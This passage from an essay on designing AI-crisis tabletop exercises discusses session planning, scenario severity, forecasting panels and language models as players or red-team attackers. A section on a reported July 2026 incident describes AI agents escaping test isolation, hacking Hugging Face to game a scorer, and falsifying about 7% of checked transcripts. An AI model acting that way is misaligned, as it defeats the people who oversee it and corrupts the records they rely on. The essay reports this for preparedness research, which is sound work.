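| Third run | 4.3 |
| Fourth run | 2.6 |
| New scenario, a quarter of whose options earlier sessions have found | 9 |
| New scenario, half of whose options earlier sessions have found | 6 |

So an organiser looking for options should hold whichever session will repeat the fewest options already found. A new scenario is better than a second run of an old one unless more than 40% of the new scenario's options are already on the list, and better than a third run unless more than 64% are. After four runs of one scenario, the groups would have found 87% of its options, and after ten more than 99%, so the last few of the ten Viral Uplift runs that Shenk and colleagues report may have added little. But the calculation assumes that any group could find any option. If each run brings in people from different professions,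 as RAND intends, later runs will add more than it predicts.

The 40% figure is invented, so the organiser should repeat one scenario early with a similar group and count the overlap between the two groups' lists. Repeating a scenario is also the only way to tell its effect from the group's. If one group plays the pandemic and another plays the cyberattack, their lists may differ because of the people. If the lists from two groups that both play the pandemic differ just as much, the scenario may have had little effect.

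An organiser with twelve sessions could sensibly run each of the nine scenarios once and repeat three with new players. If new scenarios produce more repeats than the first rerun did, the organiser should stop adding them and rerun earlier ones.

The scenario also has to stay the same between runs the organiser wants to compare. In 1995, RAND ran one "Day After" exercise, about a future conflict between Iran and the United States, six times in five months. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* says that the exercise evolved from run to run and that each version helped refine the ideas behind it. This is a good way to improve a scenario, but if the sixth group's advice differs from the first group's, the changes to the scenario may be the reason. It is better to make the improvements in two or three trial runs, then keep the text fixed.

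Measuring how much each factor matters takes many more sessions. By the earlier calculation, detecting a difference of 5 options takes about 23 teams in each condition. Running each of the nine scenarios eight times makes 72 sessions, and every level of every factor appears in 24 of them. Those 72 sessions can test cause, actor, speed and availability together, provided that the effect of one factor does not depend much on the others. Few organisers could run this many sessions, though RAND, which has run hundreds of its simulations, probably could.

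## Including severe outcomes

The nine scenarios in the grid differed in cause, actor, speed and availability of the model, but the grid did not specify how bad the crisis would get. Organisers disagree about how severe to make it. A severe outcome is one with mass casualties, lasting loss of control over AI systems, or comparable harm. Including one may expose gaps that a milder crisis would not, but players may refuse to believe the story, give up, or leave thinking the disaster is likelier than it is.

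### What a severe scenario can reveal

A mild crisis mostly tests whether people use the tools they have. If AI agents stop a city's water pumps for six hours, the city copes by sending out tanker trucks. If the pumps stay off for two weeks across a region, every city needs the same trucks, hospitals have to move patients, and mayors may need powers that no law gives them. A severe crisis can also break the tools people would use to respond. A plan that begins with a phone call to the supplier works in a small outage but fails if the phones are down too.

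Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to assess the most challenging AI scenarios immediately, because such scenarios are becoming more plausible, could arrive soon and would do enormous damage. These are good reasons to spend some sessions on severe scenarios, but they don't show that those sessions will produce useful options.

### What the players of Robot Insurgency lacked

RAND held its four runs of Robot Insurgency, in which players learn only in the second turn that rogue AI agents launched the cyberattack, over two months beginning in spring 2025. The 50 players were distributed very unevenly:

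| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former officials | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Smith and colleagues often report how many runs raised a point but not which ones, so readers can't tell whether the officials in run 4 and the junior analysts in run 3 noticed different gaps.

In the first turn, players wanted to strengthen the defences of vital infrastructure and military communications, and to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. All four groups doubted that the government could shut down selected machines on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, and many would be imports, so foreign companies would have to help. Their best guide to which infrastructure to unplug first was the government's general list of critical sectors, which was too coarse to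 act on.

Six of the nineteen entries in the final list come from the second turn. The right-hand column below gives a judgement about each of the six, not a RAND finding.

| What players lacked once they knew about the agents | Would a milder crisis have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| A way to counterattack | Probably not |
| Rules for when and how to fight an AI agent | Probably not |
| A back channel to Beijing about rogue agents | Probably not |
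| An understanding of the agents' aims, and a way to communicate with them | Partly, if a single agent misbehaved |
| Communications that the agents could not compromise | Perhaps, in a large network failure |
| Backup systems for finance, food and health care | Yes, in a long power cut |

Players in every run wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics with a burst of energy and would probably also ruin equipment that hospitals and water companies needed. In two runs, players argued about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others warned that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

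Every group also proposed large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society. Players in only one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the networks that everyone would use to coordinate. This is the best example in the report of a gap that a mild scenario would probably not reveal. But a severe scenario doesn't guarantee that players will notice the gap, since the other three groups apparently faced the same problem without mentioning it.

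### What the players of Viral Uplift lacked

In Viral Uplift, RAND's pandemic scenario, several governments and other groups also race to get weapons like the virus that escaped. Shenk and colleagues report that players' advice depended on a few disputed judgements. Players disagreed about whether AI makes biological threats somewhat worse or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or target the people who might misuse them. They also had to decide what would justify escalation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

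The players lacked good ways to find out who was acquiring such weapons, and they wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance, to give early warning of an outbreak. They would probably have asked for this in an ordinary pandemic too. Their request to monitor the spread of weapons depends much more on the severe part of the scenario, in which others try to copy the virus.

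### No milder version for comparison

RAND has not published a milder version of either scenario, so nobody knows how many of these requests came from the severity. The closest comparison in the series is Two Moonshots, a scenario about a race to AGI in which nobody attacks anyone. According to Girven, its players repeatedly asked for credible technical checks, better ways to work with AI companies, fast analysis of AI threats and the ability to act quickly. The players of Robot Insurgency also wanted fast analysis and partnerships with AI companies, so these needs can come up without a disaster. Girven does not list backup systems or ways to fight an agent among the common themes for Two Moonshots, but the scenario's subject may explain this just as well as its lower severity.

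Comparing the two turns of Robot Insurgency has a similar problem, because as the crisis got worse between turns, the players also learned who was responsible and had more time to think. A proper test would tell every group that the agents were responsible, but confine the agents to one company's network in half the groups and let them spread worldwide in the rest. Splitting RAND's four runs evenly between these two versions would not be enough, since by the earlier formula the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 17 options.

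Smith and colleagues plan something similar for future runs, in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly or the country's infrastructure may be better protected. If players with good backups stop asking for half the other things on the list, backups are probably the best place to start.

### Disbelief and fatalism

Players who think a scenario is absurd may spend the session saying so. In RAND's study of biological attacks, for example, one team disputed its scenario. If the players are right, the organiser should change the scenario.

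It helps to build the crisis from steps that have already happened somewhere, and to have a technical expert check the rest beforehand. The facilitator can then give players two minutes to write down what they find unbelievable, collect the notes and ask everyone to assume that the event has happened. The objections go into the results, because the organiser learns something about the scenario if, for example, five of twelve players call the same step impossible.

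Some organisers try to make the story more vivid instead. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes an exercise that NTI, a nonprofit working on nuclear and biological threats, held with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In the scenario, senior leaders faced a pandemic that had killed 60 million people after extremists used AI to engineer the virus. NTI (2025) credits a production company with making videos for the exercise and helping to shape the story. Videos probably make players take a crisis more seriously, but they are also a powerful way to make an invented event feel likely.

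A more serious objection is that a group that thinks it has already lost will stop looking for options. Many players of Robot Insurgency said it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to rogue agents that had spread so far, but they went on to discuss what the government should have prepared before the crisis, including resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan. In some runs, RAND asked for this directly by having players work backwards from the disaster. Players who see little hope of responding can therefore still produce useful ideas about prevention, if the facilitator leaves time for them.

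NTI also published practical recommendations after its exercise on a fictional pandemic. That is mildly reassuring, but the recommendations came from the organisers, so they don't show whether the players left feeling capable or defeated. An organiser could ask players privately at the end whether they think anything they could do at work would help.

A briefing that lists only what has failed can make players despair, so it should include a few things that still work, such as hand-operated pumps or a radio network. The facilitator can also set a partial goal. "Keep water running to the hospitals" is a better task than "defeat the agents" for people who have 40 minutes.

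### Why a detailed disaster feels likely

Detailed stories are especially persuasive when each event leads to the next. Suppose the water-pump crisis needs five steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance that the story gets this far |
|---|---|
| Agents escape from the water company's control | 70% |
| They reach the network that runs the pumps | 49% |
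| They lock out the operators | 34% |
| Engineers fail to regain control within a day | 24% |
| The reservoirs run dry | 17% |

A scenario with five steps, each 70% likely given the steps before it, has only about a one-in-six chance of happening in full (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). People rarely multiply the probabilities like this. Each step makes the next one seem natural, so a reader who finds all five believable may think the ending is about 70% likely.

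The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named a closely related mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). People make it when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates on average, although the combination can't happen without the suspension. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

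Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a whole kind of disaster because one detailed version of it is improbable. AI agents could cut off a city's water in many ways. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), much higher than the chance of the one described in the briefing.

### Keeping plausibility apart from probability

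Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". Players and readers may still treat a scenario as a forecast unless the organiser separately discusses how likely it is.

The simplest way is to have the players assume that the event has happened and work out what to do, while a separate panel estimates its probability. The panel should not have played the game or watched any videos. It should get a short question with a date and a threshold, for example: "Before the end of 2028, will AI agents acting without human instructions cut off the public water supply of any city for at least 24 hours?" The question leaves out the escape, the locked-out operators and all the other details that make the story persuasive.

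The exercise's report can then give both the plausibility score and the probability, since a reader with a limited budget needs to know both. An event might score 3 on the earlier plausibility scale, because everything required for it exists somewhere, and still have a 1% chance of happening by 2028.

The organiser can also measure whether the exercise distorted the players' own views by asking them privately for the same probability estimate a week before and again at the end. Suppose their average estimate rises from 2% to 10%. Some of that rise may be justified, because an expert may have told them something new about AI agents. To check, the organiser can give a similar group the same facts on paper, without the story. If that group's average rises only to 3%, the drama probably caused most of the players' rise.

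### How the choice of judges matters

The panel's estimate depends heavily on who is on it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It brought together specialists, some of them in AI, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They explained their reasoning to one another for months. These were their median estimates of what AI would do by 2100:

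| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.4% |

An organiser who excluded every outcome with less than a 1% chance would include extinction if they used the AI experts' estimates, but not if they used the superforecasters'.

When the institute checked the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found that both AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The experts had given about a 9% chance, and the superforecasters about 2%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it that July. This is a reason to distrust low estimates of catastrophic risk that depend on slow progress. It is much weaker evidence that the experts are right about catastrophe, which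 also depends on whether people lose control of AI and fail to recover, and neither group has a record of predicting that.

A newer panel gave much higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 risks from AI over the next five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

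| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

With no new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five risks still had more than a 10% chance. These figures can't be added together, because one catastrophe could count under several risks. The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

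"Catastrophe" also has a much lower threshold here than it did in the tournament. It includes any outcome with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy. A software failure that killed nobody would count if it caused losses that large. Saeri and colleagues say that forecasting tournaments put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but with a threshold of about 800 million deaths. Much of the gap between the estimates may therefore come from the different definitions rather than the judges.

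The choice of experts probably explains some of it too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts were not proven forecasters, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that each expert rated only risks in their own field. Relying too much on AI, or using it unsafely, ranked 20th for severity when people with relevant expertise rated it, but 8th when all the experts chose their top three concerns. The survey also described each of the two futures in only one sentence, so one expert may have imagined light regulation and another an international treaty.

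An organiser can avoid much of this trouble by asking AI specialists and experienced forecasters the same precisely worded question and reporting their answers separately. Neither group's estimate should be the only basis for deciding whether to play a severe scenario. An outcome with a 0.4% chance of occurring that would kill billions of people may be more worth playing than one with a 20% chance that would cause a large financial loss.

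### Robot Insurgency and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, more than a year after RAND began running Robot Insurgency, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone telling them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network.

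OpenAI invited two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

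| Element | Robot Insurgency | July 2026 | Did it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack systems without human instructions | Yes | Agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's network | Yes |
| The culprit is unknown at first | For about a week | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 | Yes |
| Many agents are involved | They spread worldwide | About 700 worked together | Partly |
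| Nobody knows the agents' motive | Still unknown in turn 2 | They wanted to pass a test | No |
| People die and machines fail | 26 deaths; vehicles, power and water affected | Stolen credentials and a limited amount of private data | No |
| Nobody can stop the agents | They take over factories | OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19 | No |

Many of the agents had been working on impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, a very different motive from any in a story about an insurgency. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, so the attack didn't improve their results, according to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

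The incident also included problems that RAND's Robot Insurgency leaves out. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board and the internet in late May. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was, and the tests resumed. Robot Insurgency starts in the White House after the attack, so it can't test whether a warning reaches the right person inside a company weeks earlier. An organiser could add an exercise for company staff, set two months before the crisis.

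Investigators worked out the motive largely from the agents' written reasoning. But the agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts investigators checked contained small falsifications. In a future run of Robot Insurgency, the expert could tell the committee in the second turn that somebody has altered the logs. Players who had asked for a way to identify the attacker would then have to say what evidence they would trust.

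These findings are provisional. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on July 7 to 13, and had to read most of the material using AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", as did one of the investigators in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. RAND's designers deserve some credit for having players practise in 2025 for rogue agents and an unknown culprit. But the parts of the scenario that came true were among the easiest to predict. Smith and colleagues chose the subject because people already regularly discussed AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control as security risks.

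Anyone who writes enough scenarios will also eventually write one that resembles a real event. Suppose an organisation has ten scenarios, and each has an independent 10% chance of partly resembling some event in the next year. The chance that at least one does is 65%, and people will remember the match and forget the other scenarios.

The incident should change judgements about particular steps in the scenario rather than the whole of it. On the plausibility scale, agents that break into another company without instructions have moved from 2, something nobody has shown to work, to 4. Agents that take over factories around the world have not moved nearly as far. Even if the incident had matched the scenario completely, that would show only that RAND's designers had imagined the right event, not that the players' advice was good.

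### A ladder of severity for one scenario

An organiser can cover both mild and catastrophic outcomes in one exercise by making the water-pump crisis worse in steps while keeping its cause the same.

| Step | What has happened | Question it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI agents stop the pumps in one district. Operators switch the agents off within an hour | Does the person on shift notice, and may they switch the agents off without asking? |
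| 2 | The agents lock operators out of every pump in the city for a day. Nobody is hurt | Can staff run the pumps by hand? |
| 3 | The lockout lasts a week and several hospital patients die. Nobody knows who is responsible | What can the city legally do before it knows whom to blame? |
| 4 | The same thing happens in thirty cities, and phones and email are unreliable. Hundreds of people die | Does the plan work when every city needs the same trucks and nobody can call for them? |
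| 5 | Copies of the agents are running in many countries and nobody can remove them. Thousands of people have died | What can people keep running without networked computers, and which governments have to act together? |

The notetaker records the step at which each option stops working. Tanker trucks work well at step 2 but poorly at step 4, whereas training staff to run the pumps by hand helps at most steps. A city that can afford only one measure should probably choose one that keeps working through several steps.

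Two steps are enough for a two-hour session. Groups new to the subject should start at step 2, where they can solve most of the problem, because a group that starts at step 5 is more likely to give up. If the organiser wants to know how severity affects the options, groups should be assigned at random to different starting steps. Otherwise every group will have had an hour of practice before it reaches the severe steps.

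The organiser can also use the ladder to check the forecasting panel's estimates. For each step, each judge estimates the chance of a crisis at least that bad by a given date. These estimates shouldn't rise from one step to the next, because any crisis at least as bad as step 4 is also at least as bad as step 3. If a judge gives 3% for step 3 and 5% for step 4, the extra detail in step 4 has probably misled them, and the organiser should show them both numbers together and ask again.

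## Using language models as participants

An organiser who wants several groups at every step of a severity ladder will soon run out of players. Language models, AI systems that produce text, cost little and are always available, so organisers have begun to use them alongside or instead of people. A model can supply a list of risks for people to start from, play a role such as a minister or a foreign government, or attack another model automatically to find its faults. Getting many options this way is easier than getting many different kinds.

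### A list from simulated stakeholders

A language model asked simply to list the risks of an AI product tends to name familiar ones, such as bias and loss of privacy. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) tried to get less obvious answers by having a model play many stakeholders, the people who influence a product or are affected by it. They tested the method on a companion chatbot.

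Their software starts with five standard roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. The model plays each role and names others who are affected by the chatbot or have influence over it. The software adds each new role to the list unless it is nearly the same as an existing one, then has the model answer the same question in that role. It stops when no new roles appear or after a set number of rounds. For the chatbot, this added roles such as parent, clinical pharmacist and mental health researcher.

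The software then links each role to the roles it suggested, dropping weak links and breaking any loops. Playing each role in turn, the model lists risks over several rounds, and each role receives only the risks from roles that link to it. Zhou and colleagues compared three kinds of network. In a hierarchical network, risks pass down from senior roles to junior ones. A random network has arbitrary links. A small-world network has tight clusters of related roles, with a few links between clusters.

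Finally, the software ranks the risks by the network position of the roles that raised them. It can favour roles with many links, or roles with high "betweenness", which often lie on the shortest path between two others. Suppose four technicians at a water company are all linked to one another, as are four hospital staff. The only connection between the two groups is a home-care organiser, who is linked to one technician and one nurse. She has the fewest links of anyone, but all 16 paths between a technician and someone at the hospital run through her. Her risks would therefore rank last by number of links but first by betweenness.

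### How new the risks were

Five specialists in AI ethics rated risks for novelty, which Zhou and colleagues converted to a five-point scale.

| Source of the risks | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| One model, asked once | 2.32 |
| Simulated stakeholders without a designed network | 2.98 |
| Hierarchical network | 2.95 |
| Random network | 3.05 |
| Small-world network | 3.18 |
| Small-world network, with risks from bridging roles first | 3.48 |

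The choice of roles made a bigger difference than the shape of the network, which Zhou and colleagues emphasise. A small-world network that put bridging roles first scored 2.36 with just the five standard roles, about the same as a single model. Letting it find more roles raised the score by 1.12, to 3.48, while the small-world and hierarchical networks differed by 0.23. It is also doubtful that the hierarchy scored low because simulated middle managers toned down warnings from users on the way up, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. By their own definition, the links in that network run downwards.

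The way they scored novelty is a more serious problem. The specialists rated 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had produced in workshops without a starting list. A risk from the software counted only if it matched one of these, and it apparently received the matching risk's rating. Risks that the software found and the practitioners had missed therefore got no score, although the software was built to find such risks. The highest-rated example, from the simulated parent, was that people would rely on the chatbot at the expense of real relationships. The practitioners had raised overreliance too, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had described the harm.

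Only 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks (44%) matched anything from the software, which is a good reason to keep the human workshop. To test whether the software also finds risks that people miss, someone could mix its unmatched risks with the practitioners' and ask the specialists to rate them all without knowing where each came from.

### Eleven teams with two different lists

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the software's list helps people. They recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and formed 11 teams of three or four. Six randomly chosen teams received a list of risks from the network, and the other five received an equally long list from the practitioners' workshops. Each team then drew a "Futures Wheel", repeatedly asking what would happen next and writing the consequences in three layers.

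| Average number of risks per team | Network's list | Practitioners' list |
|---|---|---|
| First layer (immediate consequences) | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second layer | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Third layer | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Total | 21.1 | 15.6 |

The whole difference comes from the later layers. This is promising, because people find indirect consequences harder to think of. But if teams vary as much as the earlier sample-size calculation assumed, comparing six teams with five could reliably detect only a difference of about 10 risks, and the observed difference was 5.5. Zhou and colleagues describe some of the results as significant without reporting a statistical test. They counted the risks and sorted them by subject, but nobody rated whether the extra ones were plausible.

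The wording of the lists may also have mattered. Several entries on the practitioners' list were short and vague, such as "Possibilities of scams." The network's list had more complete sentences about particular failures, for instance that users could misunderstand advice and take medication incorrectly. It is easier to describe what happens next when the failure is specific. A fairer test would have one person rewrite both lists in the same style.

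The teams' answers also seem to have reflected the lists they read. The network's list included many ways the chatbot could fail, and teams that read it named an average of 3.5 failures or limitations of the system, while the other teams named none. The practitioners' list mentioned data breaches and privacy, and its readers named slightly more risks of that kind (1.5 against 1.0). A starting list can therefore give a group new subjects while drawing its attention away from others. Because every team received a list, the experiment can't show whether either list was better than no list.

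A safer use of the software is to help decide whom to invite. If a simulated pharmacist raises a risk that the staff had not considered, the organiser can invite a real pharmacist to the exercise. Zhou and colleagues also recommend this, and warn against giving auditors or regulators the simulated answers in place of evidence from real stakeholders. A model may produce a caricature of a disabled resident or a migrant worker, and an organiser who has never met such a person may not notice.

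### Better lists that resemble one another

One reason to be careful with AI suggestions is that they can reduce the variety of ideas, as Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) report in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*. A model may improve each person's ideas, but people who use the same model may get similar suggestions.

If ten teams each list 12 options, with no overlap, they produce 120 in total. If every team then replaces six of its own options with the same six from a model, each list still has 12 options, and perhaps better ones, but the combined total falls to 66. An organiser who runs only one session would not notice the loss. When an analyst uses the overlap between two teams' options to estimate what both missed, they should also leave out any options from a list that both teams saw.

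Fröhling and colleagues (2026) propose a division of labour in the subtitle of their foresight paper, "AI Agents for Breadth, Experts for Judgment". This division makes sense for a single group, which may well get a broader list with a model's help. But to keep that breadth across many groups, the organiser would need to use different models, or at least different simulated roles.

The benefit may also depend on the subject. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, 2026) tested AI assistance in ten workshops with 54 people. The assistance improved the quality of the assessments and people's opinion of the brainstorming when the subject was a companion chatbot, but not when it was a system for allocating kidneys to patients. According to Zhou and colleagues, Fukumura and Ito (2025) likewise found that simulated agents helped mainly with general topics.

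Ten workshops are too few to settle this, and their topics differed in more than how specialised they were. But the pattern is plausible, because most people can judge a suggestion about chatbots and few can judge one about kidney allocation. An exercise about water pumps is closer to kidney allocation, and a group without a control engineer could easily adopt a fluent suggestion that would wreck the pumps.

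### Playing a team of experts

Using a model as a player is more ambitious, because its choices are supposed to resemble those of real people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts. The results below come from a later version, which covers 214 experts in 48 teams. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now far behind the best available, so the results are mostly useful for deciding what to check in newer models.

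The players advised the US President during a confrontation between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Regardless of their advice, the weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players had to recommend a response. The two moves offered 21 possible actions in all. The models received the same briefing and descriptions of the players' backgrounds, and a single model wrote the discussion for a team of six.

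GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as considerable agreement, but a comparison with 48 human teams can easily miss a moderate difference. The models also departed from the experts on some actions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for example, chose more often to let the AI weapon help with targeting.

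The simulated players also made short statements and rarely disagreed or responded to one another, a pattern that Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Instructions stressing that the players had to discuss the matter did not change this. Longer simulated discussions led all three models to choose more actions than human teams did, so even an arbitrary choice of length influences the advice.

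The most important result for choosing participants is that changing the simulated players' age, sex or profession had no significant effect on any action. Lamparth and colleagues also found no significant effect when they described everyone on a team as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths". If a model gives pacifists and sociopaths the same advice, an organiser can't use it to find out what a more varied group would have proposed.

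Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, got a different result with Snow Globe, a program in which each player is a separate simulated agent that writes its own moves. In their game, the leaders of two invented countries were in a dispute over a province. Each leader had either a "dove" goal, to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk" goal, to pursue the national interest even by starting a war. Hogan and Brennen ran each combination of goals 20 times. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves, 4 times with one of each and 14 times with two hawks.

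The difference may be due to the separate agents, the open-ended moves, or goals specifying what a model should do much more directly than professions do. An organiser who wants simulated players to differ should probably run each one separately and give it an explicit goal. But the resulting differences would only show that a model can follow its goal, and a real minister with the same goal might think of something else entirely.

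Snow Globe is more convincing as a way to test a scenario before people play it. Hogan and Brennen also used it to run a tabletop exercise about an AI incident. The software finished in less than a minute, while a small group would need 20 minutes or more. An organiser could run a draft briefing 20 times and use the results to find missing facts or an answer that is too obvious. Twenty runs with the same model are weak evidence of what twenty groups of people would do, so they should not count towards the sample size.

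### Playing the adversary

George Mason University in Virginia has tried using models on both sides of a crisis. In its December 2023 game, a human committee and a GPT-4 committee separately advised the US government in a crisis over Taiwan. Jaffer and Jones (2024) report in *Artificial Instinct* that the model suggested plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee had considered. The human players said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas if someone had suggested them.

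This is good evidence that a model can fill gaps in a group's list, though it comes from one game and relies on what players said they would have done. The model also failed to answer some direct questions. Its advice was more defensive than the people's, whereas Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than experts. Both games began with scenarios from the same Stanford programme and used versions of GPT-4. How aggressive a model seems may therefore depend heavily on its instructions and on whom it is compared with.

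*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a university wargame from November 2025 in which 15 military representatives from twelve NATO countries faced a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model at the time, chose Russia's moves. Its instructions assigned weights to Russian institutions and priorities and penalized escalation. The participants and four outside experts on Russia judged how realistic the model's play was.

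They found its behaviour coherent and often recognisably Russian. When Norway tried to board the platform, for instance, the model sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The allies then split between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. An opponent that can divide a group this way is useful because it forces players to defend assumptions they share.

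But the experts thought this Russia was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or overreacted to a humiliation, and it showed none of the delays and confusion of a real government. Wolfe attributes this partly to the instructions, which rewarded caution and described Russia's institutions but not how its leader behaves. The model also made factual errors. It justified a safety zone by citing a maritime treaty that does not provide for one, and it offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia does not sell to Poland. A gamemaster was checking for obvious errors but did not catch these.

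No human played Russia for comparison, so we can't tell from the game whether the model was better or worse than the usual human substitute. Human substitutes have faults too. Americans played China in the 2023 game, and Jaffer and Jones suspect that these players may have made China behave as Americans would.

For now, a model is probably most useful as an assistant to the human who plays the opponent. In the water-pump exercise, the researcher playing the AI agents could ask a model for ten possible moves, check the facts and choose one. Wolfe recommends that the model state its objective at the start and then explain, each turn, which alternatives it rejected and why. This would help the researcher spot moves that sound impressive but serve no purpose. But the stated reasons may not be what produced the move, so the researcher still has to judge the move itself.

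### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

Companies can train an automated attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks and so makes similar ones more frequent. If the reward depends only on success, the attacker gets no extra reward for finding a different method once it has a reliable one.

A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. An attacker starts with ten approaches and uses them equally often. One succeeds 20% of the time and the others each succeed 10% of the time. Each round of training multiplies how often the attacker uses each approach by a factor proportional to its success rate, so use of the best one doubles relative to the others.

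| Rounds of training | Attacks that use the best approach | Overall success rate | Effective number of approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 11% | 10 |
| 5 | 78% | 18% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 99% | 20% | 1.1 |

By round 10 the attacker looks nearly twice as good, but it has almost stopped using nine approaches that still work. A company that fixed only the weakness the attacker now finds would leave the others open. Choosing human red teamers by their total score has the same problem.

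In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier finding that attacks become less varied when attackers and their targets take turns training. Over three training runs that rewarded only success, the measured difference between attacks on the same goal fell to 61–63% of its starting level, while the share of goals for which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to 58–85%.

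The narrowing took time. In two of the three runs, the attacks became more varied at first, and no run met Tava's criterion for reduced variety at either of the first two checks. A team that measures variety only early in training could easily miss the problem.

The result supports the earlier finding but has several weaknesses. Tava stopped the training early, partly because of the budget, and had already seen interim results. Stopping this way can make the final figures look more certain than they are. The attacks also grew longer, and the comparison software tends to rate longer texts as more similar. Adjusted for length, the spread fell to between 68% and 72% of its starting level, a smaller decline than in the unadjusted figures. No comparison run used a different reward, and no person sorted the attacks by type.

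An obvious remedy is to reward attacks for being different as well as for succeeding. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They had a model write a wide range of goals, then trained an attacker to make a series of attempts at each goal, with a higher reward for attempts that succeeded in a different style from the previous ones. The table shows results from their tests of whether an attacker could make a model produce unsafe text. A higher diversity score means the attacks were less alike.

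| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Trained for success alone | 96% | 0.02 |
| Trained for success and difference | 79% | 0.14 |

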